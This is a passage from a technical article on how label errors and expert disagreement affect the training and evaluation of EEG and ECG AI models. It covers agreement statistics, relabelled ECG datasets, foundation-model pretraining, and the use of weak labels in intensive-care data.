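Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 in all cases. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that *g* is the rate at which two independent readers would disagree, so AC1 rises as a condition gets rarer. Two readers who each flagged 20 of the 1,000 EEGs at random would average a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.96, almost the same as the neurologists'. In Vach and Gerke's example, two readers who each label 90% of cases positive and never agree on a negative have an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

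The main example in Zec and colleagues' paper arguably supports the critics. Three evaluators recorded whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. Agreement was 84%, kappa 0.04 and AC1 0.88. By the formula above, AC1 can't exceed the agreement between pairs, so the 84% probably counts only trials on which all three evaluators agreed. One evaluator never chose "community", while the others chose it four and six times. Kappa was low because the evaluators could not reliably recognise a community trial, which is useful to know when judging the labels.

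Researchers often describe kappa values in words, such as "moderate" for 0.4 to 0.6 and "substantial" for 0.6 to 0.8. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, applies these words to both measures, so the same ratings are "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.757). Vach and Gerke reject using the same words for both measures, as do Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. Geijer and colleagues also warn against comparing kappas between studies, because kappa depends on how common the condition is. They suggest reporting at least two measures.

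For a rare condition, the table of counts is more useful than any single statistic. A simple statistic to report with it is positive agreement, which is twice the number of cases both readers labelled positive, divided by the total number of positive labels they gave. For the two neurologists, it is 10 out of 40, or 25%. With more than two readers, researchers usually average agreement over all pairs. If five readers split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree (60%), and if they split three to two, four do (40%).

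### Seven experts and 604 bedside EEGs

The status epilepticus model used as an example throughout comes from a study that Alsherbini and colleagues published in August 2026. The study mainly aimed to measure how much a model's measured accuracy depends on which experts supply the labels. Several of its authors work for Ceribell, which makes the EEG headband and the AI and owns the experts' readings.

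The 604 EEGs came from emergency departments, intensive care units and ordinary wards in three US hospital systems. The headband has ten electrodes, fewer than a standard EEG uses, and the median recording lasted 3.1 hours. Five experts read all 604 EEGs, and two more read 382 of them. They worked independently, without the patients' histories, and marked the start and end of every seizure. They also judged whether each EEG met the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's criteria for status epilepticus, which were displayed on the screen. The AI's status epilepticus monitor looked for ten minutes of continuous seizure activity or seizures that filled at least 20% of any hour.

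When the experts sorted the EEGs into categories, such as status epilepticus, shorter seizures or no epileptic activity, they agreed about 71% of the time. AC1 was 0.67 for the five experts and 0.68 for all seven. These figures leave out EEGs on which no category had a majority, so they slightly overstate agreement. They also cover all the categories together, so they don't measure agreement on status epilepticus itself.

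A majority of the experts found status epilepticus in eight EEGs. The researchers also formed every panel of three from the five experts who had read all the EEGs, and counted an EEG as positive if two of the three said so. Between 4 and 18 EEGs were positive depending on the panel (median 10), so the prevalence in the same archive could be as low as 0.7% or as high as 3.0%.

The researchers compared the AI and the individual experts with three reference standards:

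| Reference standard | Positives | Experts' sensitivity | AI's sensitivity | Experts' specificity | AI's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all experts | 8 | 12.5–100% | 87.5% | 86.1–100% | 93.9% |
| Majority without the expert being tested | 3–8 | 60% (median) | 100% (median) | 98.7% (median) | 93.5% (median) |
| Two out of three experts | 4–18 | 50% (median) | 71.4% (median) | 98.4% (median) | 93.9% (median) |

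The middle row is fairer to the AI than the top one, because an expert who helps to form the majority is partly compared with their own answers. But the AI's higher sensitivity doesn't show that it reads EEGs better than the experts, because it also raised false alarms on about 6% of the negative EEGs, compared with less than 2% for a typical expert. An expert with a lower threshold for reporting status epilepticus would also have found more cases.

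The experts had very different thresholds for reporting status epilepticus. The published sensitivities and specificities imply that one expert reported it in a single EEG and another in about 91, although both read all 604. These two still agreed on 85% of the EEGs. Their AC1 works out at 0.83, which on its own would suggest that they were almost interchangeable, but their kappa is 0.02.

Few of the eight positives were clear-cut. Only four had the support of more than 60% of the experts. The other four therefore had majorities of three to two or four to three, and one changed vote would have made each of them negative. At least 80% of the experts agreed on 582 EEGs, but only two of these were positive. The AI found both and raised 28 false alarms, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95.2%. Limiting a test to clear cases therefore makes a model look better and leaves almost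 no positives to measure its sensitivity on.

Alsherbini and colleagues argue that most of the AI's 36 false alarms were still useful. Three were on EEGs with short seizures, 17 on EEGs with other patterns closely associated with seizures, and 13 on EEGs with significant slowing, a common sign of disturbed brain function. A doctor might well want to look at the 20 EEGs in the first two groups. But slowing is much less specific, and an alarm for status epilepticus could lead to strong drugs that these patients don't need.

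### Sleep, heart rhythms and other labels

Experts also disagree about other recordings, by amounts that depend on the task. In a study by Koren and colleagues, four specialists read six-hour EEGs from intensive care. Their agreement, measured by AC1, was 0.57 for seizure patterns and 0.86 for burst suppression, in which the EEG alternates between bursts of activity and near silence. About half of these EEGs contained seizure patterns, so kappa for seizure patterns would be similar to AC1.

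Marking where a seizure starts in the brain is harder still. In *Influences of electrode density on intracranial seizure localisation*, Chinedu-Eneh, Chiang and colleagues (2025) asked six specialists to outline the area for ten patients and found an average kappa of 0.47. Agreement was lower when the researchers left out some of the electrodes, but the specialists felt just as confident, so a specialist's confidence is not a reliable sign that others would agree.

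Sleep staging divides a night's recording into 30-second stretches and labels each one as wakefulness or a stage of sleep. In an American Academy of Sleep Medicine scoring programme, more than 2,500 scorers chose the same stage as the majority about 83% of the time. For N1, the lightest stage, agreement was 63%. A model with 83% accuracy may therefore be close to human performance, but only if its errors are spread across the stages in a similar way.

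How often ECG readers agree depends heavily on which recordings they get. In *Atrial fibrillation detection in outpatient electrocardiogram monitoring*, two cardiologists disagreed on only 124 of 2,589 recordings from portable devices (5%). In *Supervised SVM Transfer Learning for Modality-Specific Artefact Detection in ECG*, four people judged whether they could confidently see the main spike of every heartbeat in 5,334 recordings. All four agreed on only 72%, even though the task needed no diagnosis. The researchers then dropped the other 28%, which left an easier dataset.

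### A flawless model with a sensitivity of 54%

Even labels that sound accurate can make a good model look poor. Suppose 100,000 EEGs include 1,300 with status epilepticus, a prevalence of 1.3%. The labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and the model being tested is right every time:

| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status epilepticus, and the model reports it** | 1,170 | 130 | 1,300 |
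| **No status epilepticus, and the model reports none** | 987 | 97,713 | 98,700 |
| **Total** | 2,157 | 97,843 | 100,000 |

The model flags 1,170 of the 2,157 recordings labelled positive, so its measured sensitivity is 54%. The other 987 are healthy recordings with wrong labels, but each counts as a missed case. The model's measured specificity is 99.9%. In general, a flawless model's measured sensitivity equals the positive predictive value of the labels.

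The calculation assumes that every EEG either does or does not show status epilepticus, that the test set has the natural prevalence, and that the labels' error rates are known. The first assumption is doubtful for borderline EEGs.

When a condition is rare, false positive labels cause most of the error in a model's measured sensitivity. If the labels found every true case but still had a specificity of 99%, the model's measured sensitivity would rise only to 57%. If the labels kept their original sensitivity of 90% but had a specificity of 99.9%, the model's measured sensitivity would be 92%. Prevalence matters just as much. With the original labels and a prevalence of 20%, the model's measured sensitivity would be 96%. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* shows the same dependence on prevalence for several measures of accuracy.

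Wrong labels also hide differences between models. If a model had a true sensitivity of 87.5% and a true specificity of 93.9%, and its errors were independent of the labels' errors, its measured sensitivity on the same 100,000 EEGs would be 50%. That is four points below the flawless model's measured sensitivity, although the true gap is 12.5 points.

*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* gives formulas for calculating true accuracy from measured accuracy when the errors are independent. But the result depends heavily on the error rates researchers enter. If label specificity were 99.5% instead of 99%, a flawless model would score 70% instead of 54%. Measuring label specificity to within 0.25 percentage points would take about 6,100 recordings known to be negative. If researchers had a reliable way to identify those negatives, they could use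 it to test the model.

### When shared errors flatter a model

A model's errors can plausibly be independent of errors in the labels when the labels come from a different kind of test, such as a blood test. This is much less plausible when an expert labels the same trace that the model analyzes, because a faint or noisy seizure is hard for both to detect.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a made-up example of how an imperfect reference test can distort the measured sensitivity of a new test. The reference test finds only half of the people with typhoid, and the new test finds 80%. If their errors are independent, the new test finds 80% of the cases that the reference found, so its measured sensitivity is correct. If both tests tend to find the same people, with a correlation of 0.4, its measured sensitivity is 96%. Out of 200 people with typhoid, the reference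 finds 100. The new test finds 96 of these and only 64 of the other 100, but those 100 don't count as cases because the reference missed them.

In the EEG example, a model that reproduced all 100,000 labels exactly would have a measured sensitivity and specificity of 100%, but only 54% of its alarms would be correct. A model trained and tested on separate labels from the same source, especially the same machine, can learn to repeat the source's errors and so score higher than it should.

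Shared errors can also hide unequal performance. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that a model can appear accurate because it reproduces doctors' past bias. If doctors often missed a disease in women, for example, a model that misses the same cases will have a high measured sensitivity for women, while one that finds them will seem to raise too many false alarms.

### Four versions of the 2017 ECG Challenge labels

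The 2017 PhysioNet contest shows how much relabelling can change a public dataset. Teams had to sort 12,186 short, single-lead ECGs from a handheld device into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and recordings too noisy to read. Clifford, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording*, describe three versions of the labels:

- V1 came from a company hired by the device's maker, AliveCor. Someone checked about 10% of these labels.
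- V2 followed a visual check by the organisers, who moved many unreadable recordings to the noisy category.
- V3 followed a new reading of 1,129 disputed test recordings by eight experts, with at least three experts for each recording.

PhysioNet's download folder also has a file called v0, dated March 2017, which makes four versions. The changes were large in the test set but small in the training set:

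| Label | Test set, V1 | Test set, V2 | Test set, V3 | Training set, V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2,209 (60%) | 2,195 (60%) | 2,437 (67%) | 5,076 (60%) |
| Atrial fibrillation | 331 (9%) | 315 (9%) | 286 (8%) | 758 (9%) |
| Other rhythm | 1,097 (30%) | 1,015 (28%) | 683 (19%) | 2,415 (28%) |
| Too noisy | 21 (1%) | 133 (4%) | 252 (7%) | 279 (3%) |

The organisers chose the 1,129 recordings because the ten best contest programs disagreed on them. The experts, who didn't see the earlier labels, also disagreed with one another (kappa 0.245), though that figure applies only to the hardest recordings. In a breakdown that appears to go by earlier label, 54% of the new votes on 525 recordings once labelled "other rhythm" were for normal and only 24% were for other rhythm.

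This method makes good use of the experts' time, but it can't find a wrong label on which the programs all agree. The programs learned from the same training labels, so they probably made some of the same errors. The relabelling also left the training and test sets labelled to different standards. The winning programs had an average F1 of about 0.83 on the test set and 0.89 to 0.97 on the training set. Clifford and colleagues attribute this gap to overtraining, in which a program fits its training data too closely, but the different labelling standards may explain part of it.

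*Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms* (De Guio, Rienstra and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI made by Idoven, the first author's employer, on the 8,528 training recordings. Cardiologists then reread recordings on which the AI and the V3 labels disagreed, and made further corrections to the labels. After these corrections, the AI's positive predictive value rose from 75.2% to 78.0%.

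When there are two possible answers, rereading only the recordings on which the model and the label disagree can't lower the model's score, because every corrected label turns a model error into a correct answer. Recordings on which both are wrong still count as correct. De Guio and colleagues did have cardiologists look at some recordings on which the model and the label agreed, but only as illustrations. A fairer check would also reread a random sample of such recordings, without telling the reviewers which recordings were in dispute.

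### More readers and adjudication

Adding readers is the most obvious way to improve labels. If three readers each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and their errors are independent, their majority vote has a sensitivity of 97.2% and a specificity of 99.97%. The flawless model's measured sensitivity would then be 98% instead of 54%. Real readers find the same recordings difficult and have different thresholds, so the improvement will be smaller. Even panels of three readers produced the range of 4 to 18 positives in the 604 EEGs.

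In the example of 100,000 EEGs, two more readers could check only the 2,157 labelled positives and keep those that at least one confirms. This takes about 4,300 extra readings, instead of the 200,000 needed for both to read every EEG. If errors are independent, it removes all but about 20 of the 987 false positives, and the flawless model's measured sensitivity again rises to 98%. The check can't recover cases that the first reader missed, so the researchers should also reread a random sample of the negatives.

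Many published tests rely on labels from few people. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 167 datasets used to test AI on eye images. Of these, 17% had one labeller, 26% had two, and 25% had three or more. The studies didn't give the number for the rest.

Adjudication, in which another expert settles disagreements, takes little work when disagreements are rare, as with the 124 ECGs above. But most borderline cases then depend on the adjudicator's personal threshold. A strict adjudicator and a lenient one could produce quite different test sets from the same readings, so it is worth having a second adjudicator repeat a sample.

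*Ensemble-based label adjudication (EBLA)* replaces the adjudicator with software. It trains five different classifiers on cases where two measurements agree, then uses them to decide the cases where the measurements disagree. The method depends on the errors in the two measurements being largely independent. The classifiers also learn from cases that are probably easier than the ones they decide, so experts need to check their answers before anyone uses them as a reference standard.

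### Keeping the votes

A final label of "positive" looks the same whether the readers voted five to nothing or three to two. Other researchers need each reader's vote to apply a stricter rule, leave out an unusual reader or see which results depend on a single vote.

Developers can also convert votes into probabilistic labels, which give the chance that a recording is positive instead of a yes or no. If three of five readers report a seizure, the label is 0.6. Under the cross-entropy formula used for training, a model that outputs 0.6 has a penalty of 0.67, and one that outputs 0.99 has a penalty of 1.85. With a label of 1, the model that outputs 0.99 would have had the lower penalty. Developers can use the same formula to score a finished model against the spread of expert opinion, which penalizes near-certain predictions on recordings where experts disagree.

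A vote share is still not the probability that the patient has the disease, because five readers may all miss a subtle seizure. A share of three out of five is also only a rough estimate of what experts in general would say, with a 95% interval of 23% to 88%. The share also depends on how many strict and lenient readers happened to take part.

PTB-XL stores a likelihood with many of its diagnoses. A value of 0.0 means "unknown", according to *about test set*, a post on the PhysioNet contest's forum. A developer who read it as "certainly absent" would turn those diagnoses into negatives.

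Researchers can compare the model's agreement with each expert to the experts' agreement with one another. Xu and colleagues did this for seizures in recordings from brain implants because they recognised that the human labels might be wrong. If the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree among themselves, it may be as good as another expert of the same kind, but it could also have learned their shared mistakes. Researchers can also report the model's accuracy for every possible panel of experts, as Alsherbini and colleagues did, to show how much the result depends on the choice of experts.

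### Later outcomes as the standard

Researchers can check labels against what happens to the patient afterwards, which doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the trace. For status epilepticus, the evidence might include later EEGs and whether the patient improved after anti-seizure drugs. Alsherbini and colleagues couldn't use this evidence because their EEGs were de-identified and had no link to follow-up records.

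Patient outcomes are also an imperfect check on labels. Doctors mostly give anti-seizure drugs to patients whose EEGs they already find worrying, so there may be no treatment response to check in the patients they missed. A treated patient can also improve for another reason, or have real status epilepticus that resists the drugs. A later event may be weak evidence about one recording, since a stroke next year doesn't prove that today's ECG shows atrial fibrillation.

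Epilepsy surgery offers a more direct test, because if seizures stop after surgeons remove a piece of brain, that piece probably included the place where they started. Seven of the ten patients in Chinedu-Eneh and colleagues' study had a surgical result on record, and five of those seven were free of disabling seizures. Even for those five, the result can't show the exact edge of the area where seizures started, because the surgeons may have removed more than they needed to.

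## Training a model when few recordings are labelled

A hospital that has checked its labels carefully may have a few hundred it can trust and a million unlabelled recordings. Developers can use both kinds of recording by training a network in two rounds. In the first, called pretraining, the network learns the usual patterns in recordings without using labels. In the second, called fine-tuning, developers use the labelled recordings to adapt the network to a particular diagnosis. A foundation model is one that has had broad pretraining and can then be adapted to many tasks.

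### Predicting hidden parts of a signal

One way to pretrain a network is to hide part of each recording and make the network fill it in:

1. Cut every lead of an ECG into short pieces.
2. Hide some of the pieces at random.
3. Have the network predict the hidden voltages from the visible ones.
4. Compare the predictions with the true voltages and adjust the network to reduce the penalty.

For *h* hidden voltages, with true values *x*ᵢ and predictions *x̂*ᵢ, the usual penalty is the average squared error:

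penalty = (1/*h*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

The correct answers are already in the recording, so nobody has to label it. To predict them well, the network has to learn regularities such as the small P wave that normally comes before each main spike.

What developers hide affects what the network learns. If they hide only lead II, the network can fill it in by adding leads I and III, which teaches it nothing about the heart. The network can also leave out a P wave with almost no increase in squared error, because the wave has so little power. Signal-to-noise ratio has the same weakness.

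In the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network learns to predict lists of numbers that represent the hidden parts of a recording, rather than their voltages. A second, slowly changing copy of the network produces these lists from the recording, according to Al-Masud and Strodthoff's *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (2026). ECG-JEPA can be compared fairly directly with ST-MEM, which predicts voltages, because the two models are similar in size and were pretrained on the same 174,000 ECGs. When researchers trained only a final layer on top of each, ECG-JEPA had an AUROC of 0.902 on the German PTB-XL collection and ST-MEM had 0.867, according to *BenchECG and xECG* (2025).

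### Pulling two views of a recording together

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise which recordings belong together. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues, whose study of ECG foundation models appeared in January 2026, combined it with hidden leads:

1. Split each ECG into two consecutive segments and blank out some of the leads at random.
2. Have the network turn each segment into a list of numbers.
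3. Compare each list with the list from the other half of the same ECG and with lists from other ECGs.
4. Adjust the network so that matching lists become more similar and the others less so.

A common penalty for this is:

penalty = −ln [exp(*s*₊/τ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ)]

Here *s*₊ is the similarity of the matching pair, the sum covers the matching pair and all the others, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the penalty. Suppose τ is 0.2, the matching pair has a similarity of 0.8, and three other pairs have 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The penalty is then 0.09. If the network had given 0.2 to the matching pair and 0.8 to a pair with another person's ECG, the penalty would be 3.09.

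Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues also treated segments from the same patient as matches. This could teach the network to ignore differences that matter to a doctor, since a patient may be in atrial fibrillation one day and in normal rhythm another. The method also resembles how Scagnetto trained a network to re-identify people from their ECGs, so a network pretrained this way may be good at recognising patients.

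Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) combines prediction with comparison by training a network to pick out the true continuation of a signal from among other moments in the same recording. Al-Masud and Strodthoff compared CPC, JEPA and three other methods on up to 11 million ECGs, using the same network for each method. CPC gave the best results overall, and JEPA came a close second. But the type of network mattered more than the method. S4, a compact design for long sequences, did better on most tasks than a transformer (the design behind language models) and a convolutional network, regardless of the training method.

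### Fine-tuning

To fine-tune a pretrained network, developers replace its last layer with a new one that outputs a probability for each diagnosis. If the network summarises an ECG in 512 numbers, the new layer has only 513 parameters per diagnosis, so a few hundred labels may be enough to train it. Training only this layer is called linear probing. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found across 13 datasets that linear probing often isn't enough for EEG.

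Developers can instead adjust the whole network, but large adjustments based on few labels may erase what it learned in pretraining. Al-Masud and colleagues therefore adjusted the two earlier parts of each network more slowly than the new layer, the first 100 times more slowly and the second 10 times. Without this precaution, some of the models failed to train.

Al-Masud and Strodthoff recommend continuing pretraining on unlabelled recordings from the target dataset before fine-tuning. This improved results on nearly all of their tasks and needs no extra labels. Developers should leave test patients' recordings out of this pretraining.

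### ECG models with few labels

Pretraining showed its clearest benefit in a rare disease. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues pretrained a model called DeepECG-SSL on 1.9 million ECGs from Canada, the US and Brazil, then trained it on 334 labelled ECGs to distinguish two genetic types of long QT syndrome, an inherited condition that can cause dangerous arrhythmias. Pretrained models had an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.602 for versions that started from random parameters. The gap is large, although the test used only 127 ECGs.

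The study's headline figures for the same task, 0.931 against 0.850, compare two pretrained models, not a pretrained model with one trained from scratch. The model that scored 0.850 had already been trained on a million labelled ECGs.

DeepECG-SSL's advantage over a network trained only on labelled ECGs disappeared as labels became plentiful. With 1% of the training data, or about 10,000 ECGs, its AUROC was 0.09 higher. With 10% or more, the two were equal. Cleaning and rescaling the signals had a larger effect, raising AUROC by up to 0.25.

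Al-Masud and colleagues compared eight ECG foundation models with an S4 network trained from scratch. Three (ECGFounder, ECG-JEPA and their own ECG-CPC) were consistently better than S4 at diagnosis from adult ECGs. Four others, including HuBERT-ECG, which was pretrained on 9.1 million ECGs, generally failed to beat it. No foundation model was significantly better than S4 at predicting deaths, intensive-care admissions or sudden deterioration.

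They also estimated how many labels pretraining saves in detecting structural heart disease. To match S4 trained on between 250 and 1,000 labelled ECGs, the three models needed this share of the labels:

| Model | ECGs used in pretraining | Share of S4's labels needed | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-JEPA | 174,000 | 11–42% | 2.4 to 9 times fewer |
| ECG-CPC | 10.7 million | 21–40% | 2.5 to 4.8 times fewer |
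| ECGFounder | 10.7 million, with labels | 30–62% | 1.6 to 3.3 times fewer |

The abstract gives only the upper end, "3.3-9×". The largest savings also seem to come from extending the fitted curves beyond the data. The smallest training set was 1/128 of the full one, or at most about 780 of EchoNext's 100,000 ECGs, so nobody trained these models on 250 ECGs. The accuracy is also modest, with S4's fitted curve giving an AUROC of only 0.69 at 250 labels.

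### EEG models

For EEG, pretraining helped most when labels were plentiful. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared ten networks trained with and without pretraining. Pretraining raised the average score by 0.4 percentage points with 2% of the labelled training data and by 8.2 points with all of it. All ten networks benefited from pretraining when they had at least a quarter of the labels.

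Chen and colleagues suggest that a network needs a certain number of labels before it can connect general EEG patterns to a particular task. Dataset size may be another reason for the contrast with ECG. One per cent of Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues' data is 10,000 ECGs, while 2% of a typical EEG dataset may come from a handful of people. With so little data, a network could be close to guessing with or without pretraining. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining made a large difference with only 334 ECGs in the long QT study.

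Chen and colleagues also kept the full validation set when they cut the training labels to 2%, and used it to choose the best version of each network. A hospital with so few labels would not have a validation set that large. Al-Masud and colleagues reduced the training and validation sets together, which is more realistic.

When Chen and colleagues increased the pretraining data for one network from 600 to 30,000 hours, its average score on new people rose by 4.2 points. Larger networks were not consistently better. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did find that larger models tended to rank higher when only the final layer was trained, but a comparison of existing models can't separate the effect of size from the effects of design and pretraining data.

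It is less clear that EEG foundation models beat the best specialised networks. Chen and colleagues found that the foundation models did better on most of 57 tasks. Liu and colleagues tested 12 foundation models earlier in the year and concluded that specialised networks trained from scratch remained competitive. Many of the tasks in both studies involve brain–computer interfaces, such as detecting which hand a person imagines moving, so the results are less relevant to diagnosing patients.

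### A model's own labels

Semi-supervised learning uses labelled and unlabelled recordings for the same task. In its simplest form, called pseudo-labelling, developers:

1. Train a model on the labelled recordings.
2. Apply it to the unlabelled ones.
3. Keep its answers where it is confident, for instance where the probability is above 0.95 or below 0.05.
4. Treat these answers as labels, train again on everything, and repeat.

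Pseudo-labelling can help when the model learns from the unlabelled recordings how much a condition varies from patient to patient, but it can also reinforce the model's mistakes. At its usual threshold, the status epilepticus model discussed earlier would be right in only 16% of its alarms, so about five in six of its positive pseudo-labels would be wrong. A stricter threshold would remove many false alarms, but the remaining positives would mostly be obvious cases that the model already detects.

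Regi and colleagues used pseudo-labels to classify heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database in their simulated federated system. The database covers only 47 people, so the way beats are divided between the training and test sets strongly affects the measured accuracy. In one study they review, a network was 98.7% accurate when the same patients' beats were in both sets, and 94.5% accurate when the patients were different. That gap is larger than many of the improvements reported on this database.

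### Learning from a handful of examples

In few-shot learning, a model has to recognise a new category from a few examples, often one to twenty. A simple method uses a pretrained network without changing it. The network turns each labelled example into a list of numbers, and the developer averages the lists for each category. A new recording goes to the category whose average is closest. With five examples per category, one unusual patient makes up a fifth of the average, so the choice of examples can change the result considerably.

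Few-shot learning can also mean the easier task of adapting a model to a person with a small amount of that person's labelled EEG, as Liu and colleagues did. This suits a brain–computer interface, which its user can calibrate, but a hospital that has seen five patients with a rare disease needs a model that recognises the disease in a sixth patient.

### When label errors average out

Weak labels, such as billing codes or nurses' charts, are plentiful but contain errors. Whether these errors harm training depends on whether they follow a pattern. Take a group of recordings that look alike to the model, of which a share *s* has a positive label. If the model gives them all the probability *p*, the average cross-entropy penalty is:

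−[*s* ln *p* + (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *p*)]

This is lowest when *p* = *s*, so with enough data the model's output approaches the share of positive labels.

Suppose labels for status epilepticus have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and the errors are random. The model's output will approach 0.90 for EEGs that show the condition and 0.01 for those that don't. These probabilities are slightly off, but any threshold between them separates the two groups perfectly. Such labels can therefore be good enough for training even though they are useless for testing, where the same error rates gave a flawless model a measured sensitivity of 54% in the earlier example.

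Random labelling errors still increase the number of recordings a model needs. If every label has a chance ρ of being wrong, the difference between the two outputs shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ρ, and learning it takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many recordings. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% of labels are wrong and 25 times if 40% are. With few recordings, errors may not average out, because a large network can memorise each wrong label. Developers reduce this risk by stopping training when accuracy on the validation set stops improving.

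Systematic labelling errors do not average out as a dataset grows. If an ECG machine reports fibrillation whenever a certain kind of interference appears, every trace with that interference has the wrong label. A model trained on these traces learns to make the same error, and adding more of them increases its confidence in the wrong answer.

Many real errors fall in between. Nurses round times regardless of the shape of the trace, but rounding produces a wrong label only if the rhythm changed between the actual time and the recorded one, so the errors are concentrated in patients with intermittent fibrillation.

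### Nurses' charts in Amsterdam

Galanty and colleagues tested weak labels of this kind in their August 2026 study of intensive-care patients. They used ECG-FM, a foundation model pretrained on about 1.5 million ECGs, to detect atrial fibrillation and sinus rhythm. The final test used 592 readable, expert-labelled segments from 226 patients, and 117 of those segments showed atrial fibrillation.

A ready-made version of ECG-FM, already fine-tuned on MIMIC-IV-ECG, did badly. It found 97% of the fibrillation, but 64% of its alarms were false. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained model themselves, first on two public collections and then on the same collections plus 8,500 segments with nurses' labels from 119 other patients:

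| Fine-tuning data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-ECG (ready-made model) | 0.359 | 0.965 | 0.523 |
| Two public collections | 0.867 | 0.770 | 0.814 |
| Public collections and nurses' labels | 0.855 | 0.809 | 0.830 |

Galanty and colleagues suggest that label quality explains much of the difference from the ready-made model, whose MIMIC labels came from ECG machines. That model's threshold was probably too low for this hospital, which would also produce high recall and many false alarms.

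The nurses' labels improved the model slightly, by the equivalent of finding four or five more of the 117 fibrillation segments. The improvement looked about five times as large when the model was judged against other nurses' labels instead of the experts', with F1 rising from 0.743 to 0.829. Some of that extra gain may reflect charting habits the model had learned to copy. The experts' labels were also open to dispute, as the median kappa between pairs of doctors was 0.49 for fibrillation before adjudication.

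The researchers had chosen the public collections by fine-tuning and testing ECG-FM separately on four. They kept PTB-XL and Chapman-Shaoxing, a Chinese collection, because the model reproduced their labels best, with F1 scores for fibrillation of 0.92 and 0.94. The score was 0.76 on a third collection, from the US state of Georgia. This is an easy way to spot inconsistent labels, but Galanty and colleagues warn that a model can score well by learning a machine's systematic errors. They also suspect that wrong labels in the training data explain some of the final model's mistakes, which included reading pacemaker rhythms as sinus rhythm.

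The study did not include a version of the model trained from scratch, so it can't show how much pretraining contributed. The researchers mention an earlier network, trained from scratch on about 10,000 recordings, that had an F1 of 0.64 to 0.67, but it was tested on different patients and counted atrial flutter as fibrillation.

### Clifford's objection

Clifford argued in August 2026 that, for foundation models in cardiology, large-scale pretraining has generally not been shown to work significantly better than training a more suitable model directly on the target data. Most of the evidence he cites comes from image models. In one study, pretraining on everyday photographs sped up the training of medical image models but hardly improved their final accuracy. Those results are only loosely relevant to an ECG model pretrained on other ECGs, because its pretraining data is much closer to its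 target data.

*How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* provides the strongest recent evidence for pretraining over training from scratch. ECG-FM, a pretrained model, had an average AUROC of 0.882 across six benchmarks. Among models trained from scratch, the best convolutional network had 0.812 and the best transformer 0.784. The gap of 0.07 is large, but the comparison did not include S4, a state-space model. Al-Masud and colleagues did test S4, and ECG-FM beat it less consistently than the three leading models did.

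A weak baseline can make pretraining look better in other studies too. On PTB-XL, *BenchECG and xECG* reports an AUROC of 0.923 for ECG-JEPA after fine-tuning, against 0.891 for a supervised network trained for the study. It also lists two published supervised models with 0.913, which reduces the lead from 0.032 to 0.010. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) compares pretrained models with a randomly initialised encoder, the part of a network that summarises the signal. With 10% of the labels for structural heart disease, the best pretrained model scored 81.7 and the random encoder 71.3. The comparison is fair only if the random encoder is then trained as thoroughly as the pretrained models.

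Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining by training the same network with and without it. This doesn't settle Clifford's point, because a network designed for pretraining may be a poor choice without it. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues saw this when they trained networks from scratch to detect a weakened left ventricle, a task with more than 500,000 labelled ECGs. Their small network, with 1.5 million parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.909, while the design behind DeepECG-SSL, with 90 million, apparently reached only 0.839.

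To answer Clifford, researchers need to compare a pretrained model with the best network they can train from scratch on the same labels, and give both the same amount of tuning. They must also keep the test recordings out of pretraining. Al-Masud and Strodthoff note that ECG-JEPA benefited in their tests because some of its pretraining collections were also test collections, even though its pretraining did not use the labels.

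Al-Masud and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to this standard, and it supports a narrower version of Clifford's claim. Many ECG foundation models do not beat a good network trained from scratch, and with 100,000 labels or more, even the best may add little. With a few hundred or a few thousand labels, the best ones offer a real advantage. A hospital can get this advantage cheaply by downloading a published model, but it should still train an S4 network on its own labels for comparison.

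### Labels for the test

None of these methods produces labels suitable for testing the model. Pseudo-labels are unsuitable because a model tested against its own answers would score 100%. Weak labels are also unsuitable, since testing against the nurses' charts in Amsterdam exaggerated the improvement.

Learning more efficiently also doesn't reduce the number of labels needed for testing. Pretraining might let a network learn status epilepticus from 100 labelled EEGs instead of 1,000, but researchers would still need 139 positives to measure its sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. With 8 cases in every 604 EEGs, experts would have to read about 10,500 to find that many. Even in Amsterdam, with 117 fibrillation segments, the margin of error on a recall of 0.809 is about plus or minus 7 points, which is larger than the 4-point gain from the nurses' labels. A team with a fixed budget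 for expert labelling should therefore set aside enough for the test set first, and use pretraining and weak labels to make up for the smaller training set.

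## Testing the model and judging its claimed accuracy

Developers first test a finished model on patients they set aside from their own data. They then test it at another hospital, in separate groups of patients, and finally on live data without showing the results to doctors. Accuracy often falls in these later tests, and a mistake in the first test can make a useless model look nearly perfect.

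### Keeping each patient on one side of the split

If developers cut recordings into beats or short segments and split them randomly between the training and test sets, most patients end up in both. The model can then score well by recognising patients. Researchers call this error data leakage.
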